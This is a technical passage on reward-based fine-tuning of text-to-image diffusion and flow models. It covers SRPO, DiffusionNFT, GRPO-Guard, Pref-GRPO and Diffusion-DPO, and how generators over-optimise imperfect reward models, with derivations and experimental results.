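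$$r_{\text{SRPO}}=r(c_{\text{wanted}},x)-r(c_{\text{unwanted}},x)$$

Any part of the score that depends only on the image, such as a general bonus for reddish pictures, cancels out, as it does in Su and colleagues' pairs of one image with two captions. The method works less well with words that were rare in the reward model's training data, such as "cyberpunk".

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev with several methods, using HPSv2.1 as the reward model each time. Trained annotators then rated images for 500 prompts on a four-level scale.

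| Method | GPU hours | HPSv2.1 score | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 16 | 0.298 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 24 | 0.296 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 480 | 0.297 | 3.7% |
| SRPO's noise method, ordinary reward | 16 | 0.294 | 3.9% |
| Full SRPO | 5.3 | 0.289 | 29.4% |

Every method that trained on the ordinary score raised it, yet annotators rated fewer of the resulting pictures excellent. Full SRPO left the score unchanged and did far better with the annotators. Since the noise method alone brought no improvement, most of the gain seems to come from the paired prompts. The comparison also favours SRPO because the words added to its prompts targeted realism, one of the qualities the annotators rated, while the other methods had no such target.

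### DiffusionNFT: adding noise to finished pictures

When a reward has no usable gradient, an old alternative is to generate pictures and train on them with the usual denoising loss, giving the high-scoring ones more weight. In the ReFL experiments, this made Stable Diffusion worse, and annotators preferred the result to the original only 39.5% of the time. Xu, Liu and colleagues blame the weights, which ran from 0 to 1, so the model was still trained to imitate bad pictures, only less strongly.

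DiffusionNFT (negative-aware fine-tuning) also trains the generator to move away from bad pictures. For each prompt, an older copy of the generator makes a group of pictures. Each picture's reward $r$ becomes a weight $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$q=\frac12+\frac12\,\text{clip}\Big(\frac{r-\bar r}{Z},\,-1,\,1\Big)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $Z$ is a scale, such as the standard deviation of rewards across all prompts. If the average is 0.5 and $Z$ is 0.25, a picture with a reward of 0.7 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with a reward of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.1.

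Training then adds fresh noise to each finished picture, just as in pretraining, which gives a noisy image $x_t$ and a known target velocity $v=\epsilon-x_0$. From the old copy's velocity $v_{\text{old}}$ and the current network's velocity $v_\theta$, the method forms two mixtures:

$$v^+=(1-b)\,v_{\text{old}}+b\,v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+b)\,v_{\text{old}}-b\,v_\theta$$

The positive velocity $v^+$ moves from the old velocity towards the current one, and the negative velocity $v^-$ moves the same distance the other way. The constant $b$ sets that distance. The loss fits both to the target:

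$$L_{\text{NFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[q\,\|v^+-v\|^2+(1-q)\,\|v^--v\|^2\Big]$$

For a single picture, multiplying out the squares shows that the loss is lowest when

$$v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}=\frac{2q-1}{b}\,(v-v_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose $b=1$, one component of the old velocity is 2, and its target is 3. With a weight of 0.9, the best new value is 2.8, which is 80% of the way to the target. With a weight of 0.1, it is 1.2, the same distance in the opposite direction. A weight of 0.5 leaves the velocity at 2. In practice, many pictures can lead to the same noisy image, so the network learns the average of these shifts.

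The negative part is essential. When Zheng and colleagues removed it, rewards collapsed almost immediately.

Computing the loss requires only the finished picture, its weight and some new noise. The loss doesn't depend on how probable each sampling step was, so developers don't have to store the sampling path or make the sampler random, and can generate the pictures with any fast sampler.

The old copy follows the current network slowly. Replacing it completely after every round made training fast at first but then unstable. Because the old copy moves, it limits each change but not the total drift from the original generator. Xu, Gao and colleagues describe a version that also penalises the squared difference between the current network's velocity and the original generator's.

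Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO on four rewards. In their main result, DiffusionNFT scored 0.98 on GenEval after about 1,000 rounds, while the public Flow-GRPO model scored 0.95 after more than 5,000. When both methods started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without guidance, Flow-GRPO reached 0.97 after 4,000 rounds, so DiffusionNFT's advantage is mainly speed.

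In a longer run with five rewards, the average ImageReward score rose to 1.49, compared with 0.85 for the untuned generator with guidance. ImageReward was not one of the five, but PickScore and HPSv2.1 were, and they also learned from human choices. Zheng and colleagues didn't report human ratings.

DiffusionNFT also trained without guidance throughout, the setting in which Qwen-Image-2.0 lost styles and world knowledge. It would be worth checking whether DiffusionNFT lost them too.

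### Costs and kinds of reward

| Method | What training must store | Sampler | Reward | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Noisy images along each path | Random | Any score | – |
| ReFL, DRaFT-LV | Intermediate results for one step | Usual sampler | Differentiable | 16 and 24 GPU hours, against 480 for DanceGRPO |
| AlignProp | Checkpoints along the sampling chain | Differentiable | Differentiable | 48 minutes, against 23 hours for DDPO |
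| SRPO | Intermediate results for one step | Usual sampler | Differentiable | 5.3 GPU hours, against 480 for DanceGRPO |
| DiffusionNFT | Finished pictures and their weights | Any | Any score | 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO |

The speeds in different rows are not comparable because the teams used different generators, rewards and stopping points. A generator can also raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors, so reaching a given score faster does not necessarily mean that the images improved faster.

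All these methods still have to generate images. SRPO can work with one image per update, while DiffusionNFT needs a group of images for each prompt to calculate the weights. But DiffusionNFT never backpropagates through the reward model, which matters when that model has tens of billions of parameters.

Developers can sometimes make a reward differentiable. Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression so that gradients could pass through it. *LaSRO*, a method covered in the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), trains a second network to imitate a reward that has no gradient. The generator could learn to exploit that network's errors.

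Recently, Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT with their Arena reward model, while Xu, Gao and colleagues tuned Qwen-Image-2.0 with a GRPO-based method.

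## When the reward rises and the images get worse

A reward model learns from pictures that people have judged. As fine-tuning proceeds, the generator makes pictures that look less and less like the ones the reward model learned from, so its scores can be badly wrong. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the pictures get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Raising the score by exploiting the reward model's errors is called reward hacking.

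*GARDO* (2025) defines the problem formally. Let $r$ be the true reward, meaning what people would really think of a picture, and $\hat r$ the reward model's score. If $J(p,r)$ is the average reward of the pictures from generator $p$, reward hacking occurs when

$$J(p,r)<J(p_{\text{ref}},r)\quad\text{for some }p\in\arg\max_{p'}J(p',\hat r)$$

In words, a generator with the highest possible score is worse than the one that training started from.

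Image quality falls when the reward model's errors grow as the pictures become less familiar to it, because the highest scores then go to the pictures it misjudges most. Random errors alone would only make training less effective. Suppose half the variation in a generator's scores comes from real quality and half from independent error, both normally distributed. Pictures that score 2 points above average are then about 1 point better on average, so training on the score would still improve quality, but only about half as much as the score.

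Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, and tracked three scorers not used in training. With GenEval as the reward, the GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, but the three scorers' average fell by 16%. With PickScore as the reward, their average rose by 16%, but the generator produced nearly the same face from every random start and distorted people's bodies. All three scorers also learned from human preferences, so they may miss the same flaws as PickScore.

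Human raters noticed a decline too. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 12 expert evaluators compare Stable Diffusion 3 before and after Flow-GRPO training. Training on PickScore raised the score from 21.70 to 22.82, but the evaluators judged the image quality to be lower.

### What the damage looks like

The type of damage depends on the reward. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on the reward model HPSv2. From about step 160 the pictures were heavily oversaturated, while the score kept rising. Training on UnifiedReward instead gradually made the pictures unnaturally dark. When Wang, Liang and colleagues rewarded correctly spelled text, the lettering took up more and more of each picture until little else was left.

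The same bias can help one generator and harm another. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (*Follow-Your-Preference*, 2025) studied two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, on inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of an image. They used reward models to pick the best and worst of 16 candidates and trained on these pairs with DPO, so the reward models' biases reached the generators through the labels. HPSv2 led to bright, detailed and vivid images, and PickScore to dim, simple and muted ones. HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vivid images garish but improved the plain ones from FLUX.1 Fill.

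As the researchers added more data labelled by HPSv2, the scores from four reward models rose but GPT-4's ratings eventually fell. GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between several reward models as independent confirmation.

Ban and colleagues found two other faults when they examined 205 failures of a tuned FLUX.2-dev. The generator added unrequested garbled text, such as meaningless strings on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism, even when the prompt named a storybook illustrator's style. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that every type of reward it tested, including rewards for matching the prompt, gave high scores to images with unrealistic artefacts. Adding a separate reward against artefacts reduced them.

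### Why the pictures become alike

Some loss of variety would occur even with a perfect reward model. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain this by dividing the pictures for a prompt into types, such as close-ups and wide views. If type $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the pictures and has an average reward $\bar r_k$, training on reward alone changes its share at the rate

$$\frac{dw_k}{d\tau}=w_k\Big(\bar r_k-\sum_j w_j\bar r_j\Big)$$

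where $\tau$ measures the amount of training. Types with above-average rewards grow and the others shrink. Suppose close-ups and wide views start out equally common, and close-ups score 0.1 higher. After 10 units of training, close-ups make up 73% of the pictures, and after 50 units more than 99%. People may like close-ups only slightly more, or like having a choice, but a reward model that scores one picture at a time can't take the mix into account.

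A KL penalty stops this process partway. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy in this example would make close-ups 73% of the time. But the penalty that Flow-GRPO uses is weakest in the early denoising steps, where most of the variety is determined. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the variation between pictures. The penalty at each step is divided by the variance of the added noise, which is largest in those early steps. With Flow-GRPO's noise settings, a given change in velocity is penalised 81 times as much at $t=0.1$, when the picture is nearly finished, as at $t=0.9$.

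Their method removes that division, applies the penalty only to the first four steps, and leaves the later ones free. It also adds a bonus for unusual pictures. A network called DreamSim estimates how similar the pictures in a group look to people, and an algorithm sorts them into clusters. A picture in a cluster of $n_k$, out of $N$ pictures for the prompt, gets the reward

$$R_i=r_i+\lambda\sqrt{N/n_k}$$

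If 20 of 24 pictures are close-ups and 4 are wide views, the square root is 1.10 for a close-up and 2.45 for a wide view. The bonus depends only on rarity, so a picture that is unusual because of a mistake also gets it. A large $\lambda$ could therefore reward strange pictures.

In three comparisons with Flow-GRPO, the method raised DreamSim's measure of variety by 14% to 19%, and scores from the reward models used to check quality were slightly higher. Part of that gain in variety is expected because the training bonus also relies on DreamSim, but three other measures also improved. The Flow-GRPO runs had no KL penalty, because the researchers found that it slowed the gains in quality too much. The comparisons therefore don't show how much better the method is than an ordinary KL penalty.

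### Limiting how far the generator moves

The usual protection against over-optimisation is a stronger KL penalty, but it can prevent most of the improvement. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, training with the penalty raised PickScore only from 21.70 to 21.84, an eighth of the gain without it. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.80 with the penalty and to 0.91 without it. Mao and colleagues add that a weak penalty fails to prevent reward hacking, so developers have to search for a suitable weight.

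The penalty also applies equally to good and bad changes. *GARDO* points out that the reference model has faults of its own, and the penalty discourages the generator from correcting them.

Early stopping is simpler. Developers save copies of the generator during training and keep the one rated best by a judge other than the reward model. The judge can be wrong, and stopping early can prevent the generator from learning skills that take longer to develop. In Zhang and Liu's experiments, spatial relations that had seemed impossible for the generator improved mainly late in training.

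#### Correcting the clipping in GRPO

GRPO already limits each update by clipping $\rho_t$, the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a sampling step. Wang, Liang and colleagues found that this works badly for image generators. Let $\Delta$ be the old average next image minus the new one, $s=\sigma_t\sqrt h$ the standard deviation of the noise added at that step, and $z$ the noise drawn. Then

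$$\log\rho_t=-\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2s^2}-\frac{\Delta\cdot z}{s}$$

The first term is never positive, so it lowers the ratio whichever way the policy moves. The second term is as likely to be positive as negative. In the Flow-GRPO run examined, no ratio exceeded the upper limit at any step, so clipping never restrained the updates towards high-scoring pictures. Many ratios fell below the lower limit, but only at the last step.

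GRPO-Guard, their correction, removes the first term and multiplies the rest by $s$, which leaves

$$\log\hat\rho_t=-\Delta\cdot z$$

The average is now zero, and the spread depends less on the timestep. The method also reweights the steps, because some had gradients about 20 times as large as others. After this correction, the largest gradient was about 2.5 times the smallest.

The last two columns of the table give the average score from the three scorers left out of training, with the untuned generator's average set to 1.

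| Generator and reward | Reward, ordinary GRPO | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Other scorers, ordinary GRPO | Other scorers, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, text accuracy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text accuracy | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

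GRPO-Guard reached almost the same reward with less damage in every case, and human evaluators also preferred its image quality on the GenEval and text tasks. The correction adds almost no computation. It does not remove the problem, because clipping limits the size of each update but not their total. In the first row, the other scores still fell by 11%. Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot repair errors in the reward model itself.

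### Changing what the generator is rewarded for

Wang, Li and colleagues blame much of the damage on GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences between scores. Their method, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with win rates. A reward model trained to compare two pictures judges every pair in a group of $G$, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

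$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf 1(x^i\succ x^j)$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if picture $i$ wins and 0 if it loses. GRPO then calculates advantages from these win rates as usual.

The test used FLUX.1-dev and a benchmark of 600 prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring how well the images followed them. The untuned generator scored 61.3. Training on UnifiedReward's scores raised this to 63.6, and training on win rates calculated from the same scores raised it to 64.3. Training with the pairwise reward model raised it to 69.5, so most of the measured gain came from changing the reward model. Win rates alone still made a visible difference by greatly reducing the drift towards dark pictures.

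The researchers' explanation for this is incomplete, because GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation. In a group of eight with a clear ranking, the top picture always gets an advantage of 1.53, whether it is slightly or far better than the next one. Win rates therefore still turn small differences into large advantages. They do limit the influence of a single extreme score, which could otherwise give one picture an advantage of up to 2.65. This may be why they help, since a picture that exploits an error in the reward model can get such a score.

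Comparing every pair also takes longer. With groups of 8, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With groups of 16, it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

Another approach is to keep updating the reward model during fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues trained it to distinguish new pictures from good reference pictures, made by the stronger generator Qwen-Image, whenever the new pictures had a higher average score. The reward model therefore learns from unfamiliar pictures as they appear. PickScore reached 22.78, almost as high as with Flow-GRPO, and evaluators preferred the new method's image quality in 70% of comparisons. Image quality was still somewhat worse than the untuned generator's. The method also changes the goal by rewarding the generator for resembling the reference pictures.

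Developers can also combine several reward models, hoping that their errors cancel out. Shen, Yuan and colleagues averaged the rankings of nine reward models. On their larger benchmark, GPT-4 rated the results close to those from the best single reward model for both generators. The best single model was PickScore for one generator and HPSv2 for the other, so with averaging they didn't need to know which to choose. Averaging cannot remove a bias that most of the models share, and it requires running all of them.

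### The Arena experiment

Ban and colleagues' October 2026 study is the most detailed test of combined rewards. They tuned FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, using DiffusionNFT and 10,000 prompts from the Arena website. For each of the two preference reward models, the table shows the tuned generator's win rates over the untuned one on 1,000 other prompts, again with Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge.

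| Rewards used in training | Arena reward model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| The same, with constraints on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.520 |
| The same, with constraints only where they apply | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| The previous row, plus a veto for known faults | 0.635 | 0.571 |
| Average of the last two generators | 0.660 | 0.626 |

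Tuning on preference alone brought no clear improvement. The 95% interval for 0.507 runs from 0.480 to 0.533, and the interval for PickScore lies entirely below 0.5. The tuned generators increasingly left out things requested in the prompts. This can happen because, in a single overall score, a more attractive picture can make up for a missing object.

Preference-only training did more harm to Ideogram-4, a generator that started with a much higher Arena rating. The win rate was 0.266 with the Arena reward model and 0.334 with PickScore, even though these runs included an extra reward for correct text. This may be because a stronger generator has more quality to lose, but two generators are too few to tell.

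#### Faithfulness and constraints

The faithfulness reward measures whether the picture contains what the prompt describes. Before training, a language model splits each prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average. A vision-language model answers them for each picture, and the reward is the share of yes answers. If an object is missing, the answer to a question about its colour automatically counts as a no.

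Training on this reward alone also fell short, with a win rate of 0.366 and washed-out detail. Combining it with a preference reward worked much better, but led the generator to add objects that made the requested content more obvious. For example, one prompt was for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the tuned generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

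The constraint reward penalises such additions by checking, for example, whether a plain background has stayed plain and whether the picture is free of prominent objects that nobody requested. But additions suit some prompts. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be happy to see flowers beside it. When the researchers applied the constraints to every prompt, the generator removed harmless background detail.

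They therefore added a gate that applied the constraint reward only to strict prompts. A language model labelled each prompt strict, neutral or open, and about 31% were strict. Two of the researchers also labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. The gate raised the win rate from 0.605 to 0.642 with the Arena reward model and from 0.520 to 0.581 with PickScore.

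With PickScore, however, 0.581 is hardly better than the 0.577 achieved without constraints. (The paper's text gives larger gains over the unconstrained version, 7.1 and 4.9 percentage points, than its table supports.) Scores from the second judge, GPT-5.4, show the opposite pattern, with a clear gain for PickScore and almost none for the Arena reward model.

#### Why a veto worked better than a penalty

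Ban and colleagues added one detector for garbled text and another for unwanted photorealism. The text detector examines a single picture. The photorealism detector compares that picture with the untuned generator's picture for the same prompt, since a drift in style is hard to judge from one picture. It runs only if the prompt asks for a style other than photography.

The obvious way to use the detectors would be to add their results to the total reward. The researchers instead let a detected fault cancel any positive preference reward. If $z$ is the picture's normalised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the adjusted score is

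$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

A picture with faults can score at most 0, so one with garbled text and a score of 1.5 drops to 0, while a faulty picture with a score of -0.5 keeps it. A picture without faults gets no bonus.

With the Arena reward model, the veto led to a win rate of 0.635, compared with 0.526 for adding the detectors' results to the reward. The difference was larger with PickScore (0.571 against 0.419). Ban and colleagues argue that an added reward becomes another target to exploit, because the generator can earn it just by satisfying the detectors. A veto adds no such reward, and it also prevents a very high preference score from outweighing the fault, as can happen in a sum. The experiment compared only the complete methods, so it's unclear which of these reasons matters more.

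The veto did not raise the overall win rate above the 0.642 of the version without detectors, but it changed which prompts went well. The version without detectors clearly lost to the untuned generator on 204 prompts and the version with them on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Averaging the two versions' weight changes, which required no further training, produced the highest win rates, 0.660 and 0.626. Averaging two checkpoints from a single run gave only 0.644 and 0.561, so the benefit seems to come from combining different rewards.

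#### Votes from real users

Ban and colleagues also entered the tuned generators on Arena, where visitors voted blind. FLUX.2-dev's Elo rating rose from 1133 to 1190 with the gated rewards and to 1202 after averaging. The total gain of 69 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 60% against the original model. Ideogram-4, tuned with the gated rewards and the text reward, rose from 1204 to 1224, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53% against its original. This put it above every other open model on the leaderboard.

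Blind votes by real users are better evidence than scores from an AI judge, but the researchers all work for the company that runs the leaderboard. They trained one of their two preference reward models on votes from the same site and took the training prompts from there too. The tuned generators may therefore suit Arena's visitors better than they suit other people. The PickScore results make it less likely that this explains the whole gain, since PickScore was not trained on Arena votes and the combined rewards still raised the PickScore win rate from 0.461 to 0.626.

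The researchers also trained each configuration only once, and they chose its best checkpoint using the same 1,000 prompts that they used to measure the win rate. Differences of one or two percentage points could easily be luck. The large gap between preference-only training and the combined rewards is much less likely to be luck, especially as it appeared on both generators. But the researchers did not enter a preference-only generator on the leaderboard, so all the evidence for that gap comes from AI judges.

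## Direct preference optimisation for diffusion models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on the recorded preference pairs, so there is no separate reward model for it to exploit. Its loss closely resembles the one used to train a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss for language models from the same KL-penalised objective that reinforcement learning uses.

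### From the best policy to a loss

That objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. To find the best policy, take the reference model's distribution and reweight each image according to its reward:

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big)$$

The constant $Z(c)$ is the sum of $p_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ over all possible images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

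$$r(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

If we put this expression into the objective, the $p_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$\beta\log Z(c)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p^*(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $p^*$ is the best policy.

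Suppose a generator can make only two pictures and makes them equally often. Let their rewards be 1 and 0, and let $\beta=1$. The unnormalised reweighted probabilities are $0.5e\approx1.36$ and $0.5$, which sum to $Z\approx1.86$, so the best policy makes the first picture 73% of the time and the second 27%. The log ratios are then $\log(0.73/0.5)\approx0.38$ and $\log(0.27/0.5)\approx-0.62$. Each is lower than the picture's reward by $\log Z\approx0.62$, so the difference between them is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the rewards.

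For a real generator, $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible image, and nobody can compute it. Fortunately, it is the same for all images made for one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The constant therefore cancels when we compare a winner with a loser. Replacing the unknown $p^*$ with the policy under training, $p_\theta$, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{c,x^w,x^l}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\Big)$$

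This is the reward model's loss with the network's score replaced by

$$\hat r_\theta(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}$$

which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, so the substitution doesn't restrict what preferences the method can learn.

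The gradient of the loss raises the winner's log probability and lowers the loser's. As in reward model training, the update is strongest for pairs that the model orders wrongly. Each pair's update is scaled by $\beta$ and by a weight, $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(c,x^l)-\hat r_\theta(c,x^w))$, which is the probability of the wrong choice under the implicit reward. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, their language model's output degenerated.

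"Direct Preference Optimization" recommends training on pairs sampled from the reference model. If the pairs came from elsewhere, it recommends first fine-tuning on the preferred answers and using the result as the reference. Image datasets often have this mismatch. For example, Pick-a-Pic's images came from four models, and a developer may be tuning a different one.

### From image probabilities to denoising errors

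The DPO loss needs the probability of each finished picture, which takes far too long to compute for a diffusion model. In 2023, Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO, which replaces these probabilities with the errors the network makes when removing noise.

They began by giving a reward to the whole denoising path, $x_{0:T}$, instead of only the finished picture, as *PopAlign* (2024) describes. The derivation above works for paths too, with a KL penalty between distributions of paths. The probability of a path is a product of step probabilities, and both models start from the same distribution of noise, so the log ratio for a path is a sum over its steps:

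$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

Let $\Delta_t$ be the winner's term in this sum minus the loser's. A preference dataset contains only finished pictures, so the loss has to average over the paths that could have produced them:

$$L_{\text{path}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{c,x_0^w,x_0^l}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\Big]\Big)$$

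A generator starts from noise and ends wherever its steps take it, so there is no practical way to sample paths that end at a particular picture. But adding noise to a picture is easy, so Diffusion-DPO uses noisy versions of the two pictures in place of the generator's own intermediate images. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) makes this substitution explicit in its derivation. The substitution would be exact if the generator's steps perfectly reversed the noising process, and it may become less accurate as fine-tuning changes the generator.

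The sum over all $T$ steps is still expensive. It equals $T$ times the average over a randomly chosen timestep, and the function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so Jensen's inequality allows the average to move outside:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta T\,\mathbb{E}_t[\Delta_t]\big)\le\mathbb{E}_t\big[-\log\sigma(\beta T\Delta_t)\big]$$

Training can now use one timestep at a time, but the right-hand side is a stricter loss. The original loss, on the left, depends only on the winner's average margin, while the new one also penalises each timestep at which the winner is behind. Suppose there are two timesteps, with margins $\beta T\Delta_t$ of 2 and -2. Their average is 0, so the left side is 0.69. The right side is the average of 0.13 and 2.13, which is 1.13.

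The last step removes the probabilities. Each denoising step is a normal distribution, and the logarithm of a normal density is a constant minus a scaled squared distance. *DRAGON* (2025), which also covers other ways to optimise diffusion models, uses the same property to replace log-likelihoods with squared errors. The two models' steps have the same spread, so the constants cancel, and the average log ratio depends only on how much the policy's denoising error differs from the reference model's:

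$$d_\theta(x_t)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

A negative $d_\theta$ means the policy is better than the reference model at removing noise from that picture. The final loss, as Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, restate it, is

$$L_{\text{Diff-DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big[d_\theta(x_t^w)-d_\theta(x_t^l)\big]\Big)$$

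where the average covers pairs, timesteps and draws of noise. The weight $\omega_t$ comes from the noise schedule, but developers often treat it as a constant.

To compute the loss for one pair, the program picks a timestep, adds noise to both pictures, and runs the policy and the reference model on each. Only the policy's two runs, out of four in total, need gradients. The two pictures can have separate noise, as in Lei and colleagues' version, or share it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) recommends sharing because it reduces random variation. Noise that is unusually hard to predict tends to raise the errors on both pictures, and part of that effect cancels when the loss compares them.

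### A worked example

Suppose the two models make these errors on one preference pair:

| Image | Reference model's error | Policy's error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.50 | 0.48 | -0.02 |
| Other | 0.50 | 0.53 | +0.03 |

The bracket in the loss is $-0.02-0.03=-0.05$. If the combined scale $\beta T\omega_t$ is 20, the margin is $-20\times(-0.05)=1$. The implicit reward gives the recorded choice a probability of $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, and the loss is $-\log 0.73\approx0.31$. Before training, the loss was 0.69 because the two models were identical.

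The strength of the next update is 0.27. If the rater had clicked the wrong picture, the margin would be -1, the loss 1.31 and the strength 0.73, so the mistaken label would have more influence than the correct one. The loss would also be 0.31 if the errors had risen by 0.01 and 0.06. It depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, which causes some of the method's failures.

A larger $\beta$ lets the policy satisfy the labels while staying closer to the reference model, because a smaller difference between the two changes then gives the same margin. With a scale of 5,000, a difference of 0.00001 gives a margin of 0.05, and a difference of 0.0002 gives a margin of 1.

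*The Principles of Diffusion Models* simplifies the loss at the end of its derivation by leaving out $\log\sigma$ and minimising the weighted bracket directly. Each pair's update keeps the same direction, but no longer weakens as the margin grows. The logistic function is therefore important, because without it the generator could keep lowering the loss indefinitely by getting worse at denoising the losing pictures.

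### The version for flow models

Qwen (2025), the team behind the Qwen-Image generator, used the same idea with velocities. Let $v^w$ and $v^l$ be the target velocities for the two noisy pictures. The team's loss first compares the errors on the two pictures within each model:

$$D_\theta=\|v_\theta(x_t^w,t,c)-v^w\|^2-\|v_\theta(x_t^l,t,c)-v^l\|^2$$

$D_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, and the loss is

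$$L_{\text{flow-DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,(D_\theta-D_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

This uses the same four errors as Diffusion-DPO in a different order, and $\beta$ now stands for the whole scale. With the errors from the worked example, $D_\theta$ is -0.05 and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is 0, so a $\beta$ of 20 again gives a margin of 1.

The two versions weight timesteps differently. On a straight path between image and noise, an error in the velocity equals the corresponding error in the noise divided by $1-t$. In a velocity loss, a squared noise error therefore counts 4 times as much at $t=0.5$, and 100 times as much at $t=0.9$, as it would in an unweighted noise loss. Qwen-Image's loss has no extra weight to offset this, so it emphasises the noisiest steps more, and these steps determine the picture's layout.

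To collect pairs, the team generated several images for each prompt from different random starts, and annotators chose the best and the worst. Annotators could also mark all the images as unsatisfactory, to avoid training the generator towards the least bad of several poor images. Some prompts came with a reference image, which served as the winner. If the generated images differed from it significantly, annotators marked the worst one as the loser. Such pairs can train the generator on something it cannot yet draw, but they depart further from the assumption that both images come from the reference model.

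### D3PO: comparing the steps themselves

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) adapted DPO differently in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*. They estimated that training on a whole denoising path would take more than 100 GB of GPU memory, because a path has 20 to 50 noisy images and each needs about 6 GB even with LoRA. Their method, D3PO, treats every denoising step as a separate decision, as DDPO does.

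It starts from the action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting in the best way from then on. Here the state is the current noisy image with its prompt and timestep, and the action is the next image. With a KL penalty on each step, the argument for finished pictures gives

$$Q^*(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

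where $\pi$ is the probability of a single step. The loss at timestep $t$ is then

$$L_t(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w,c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l,c)}\Big)$$

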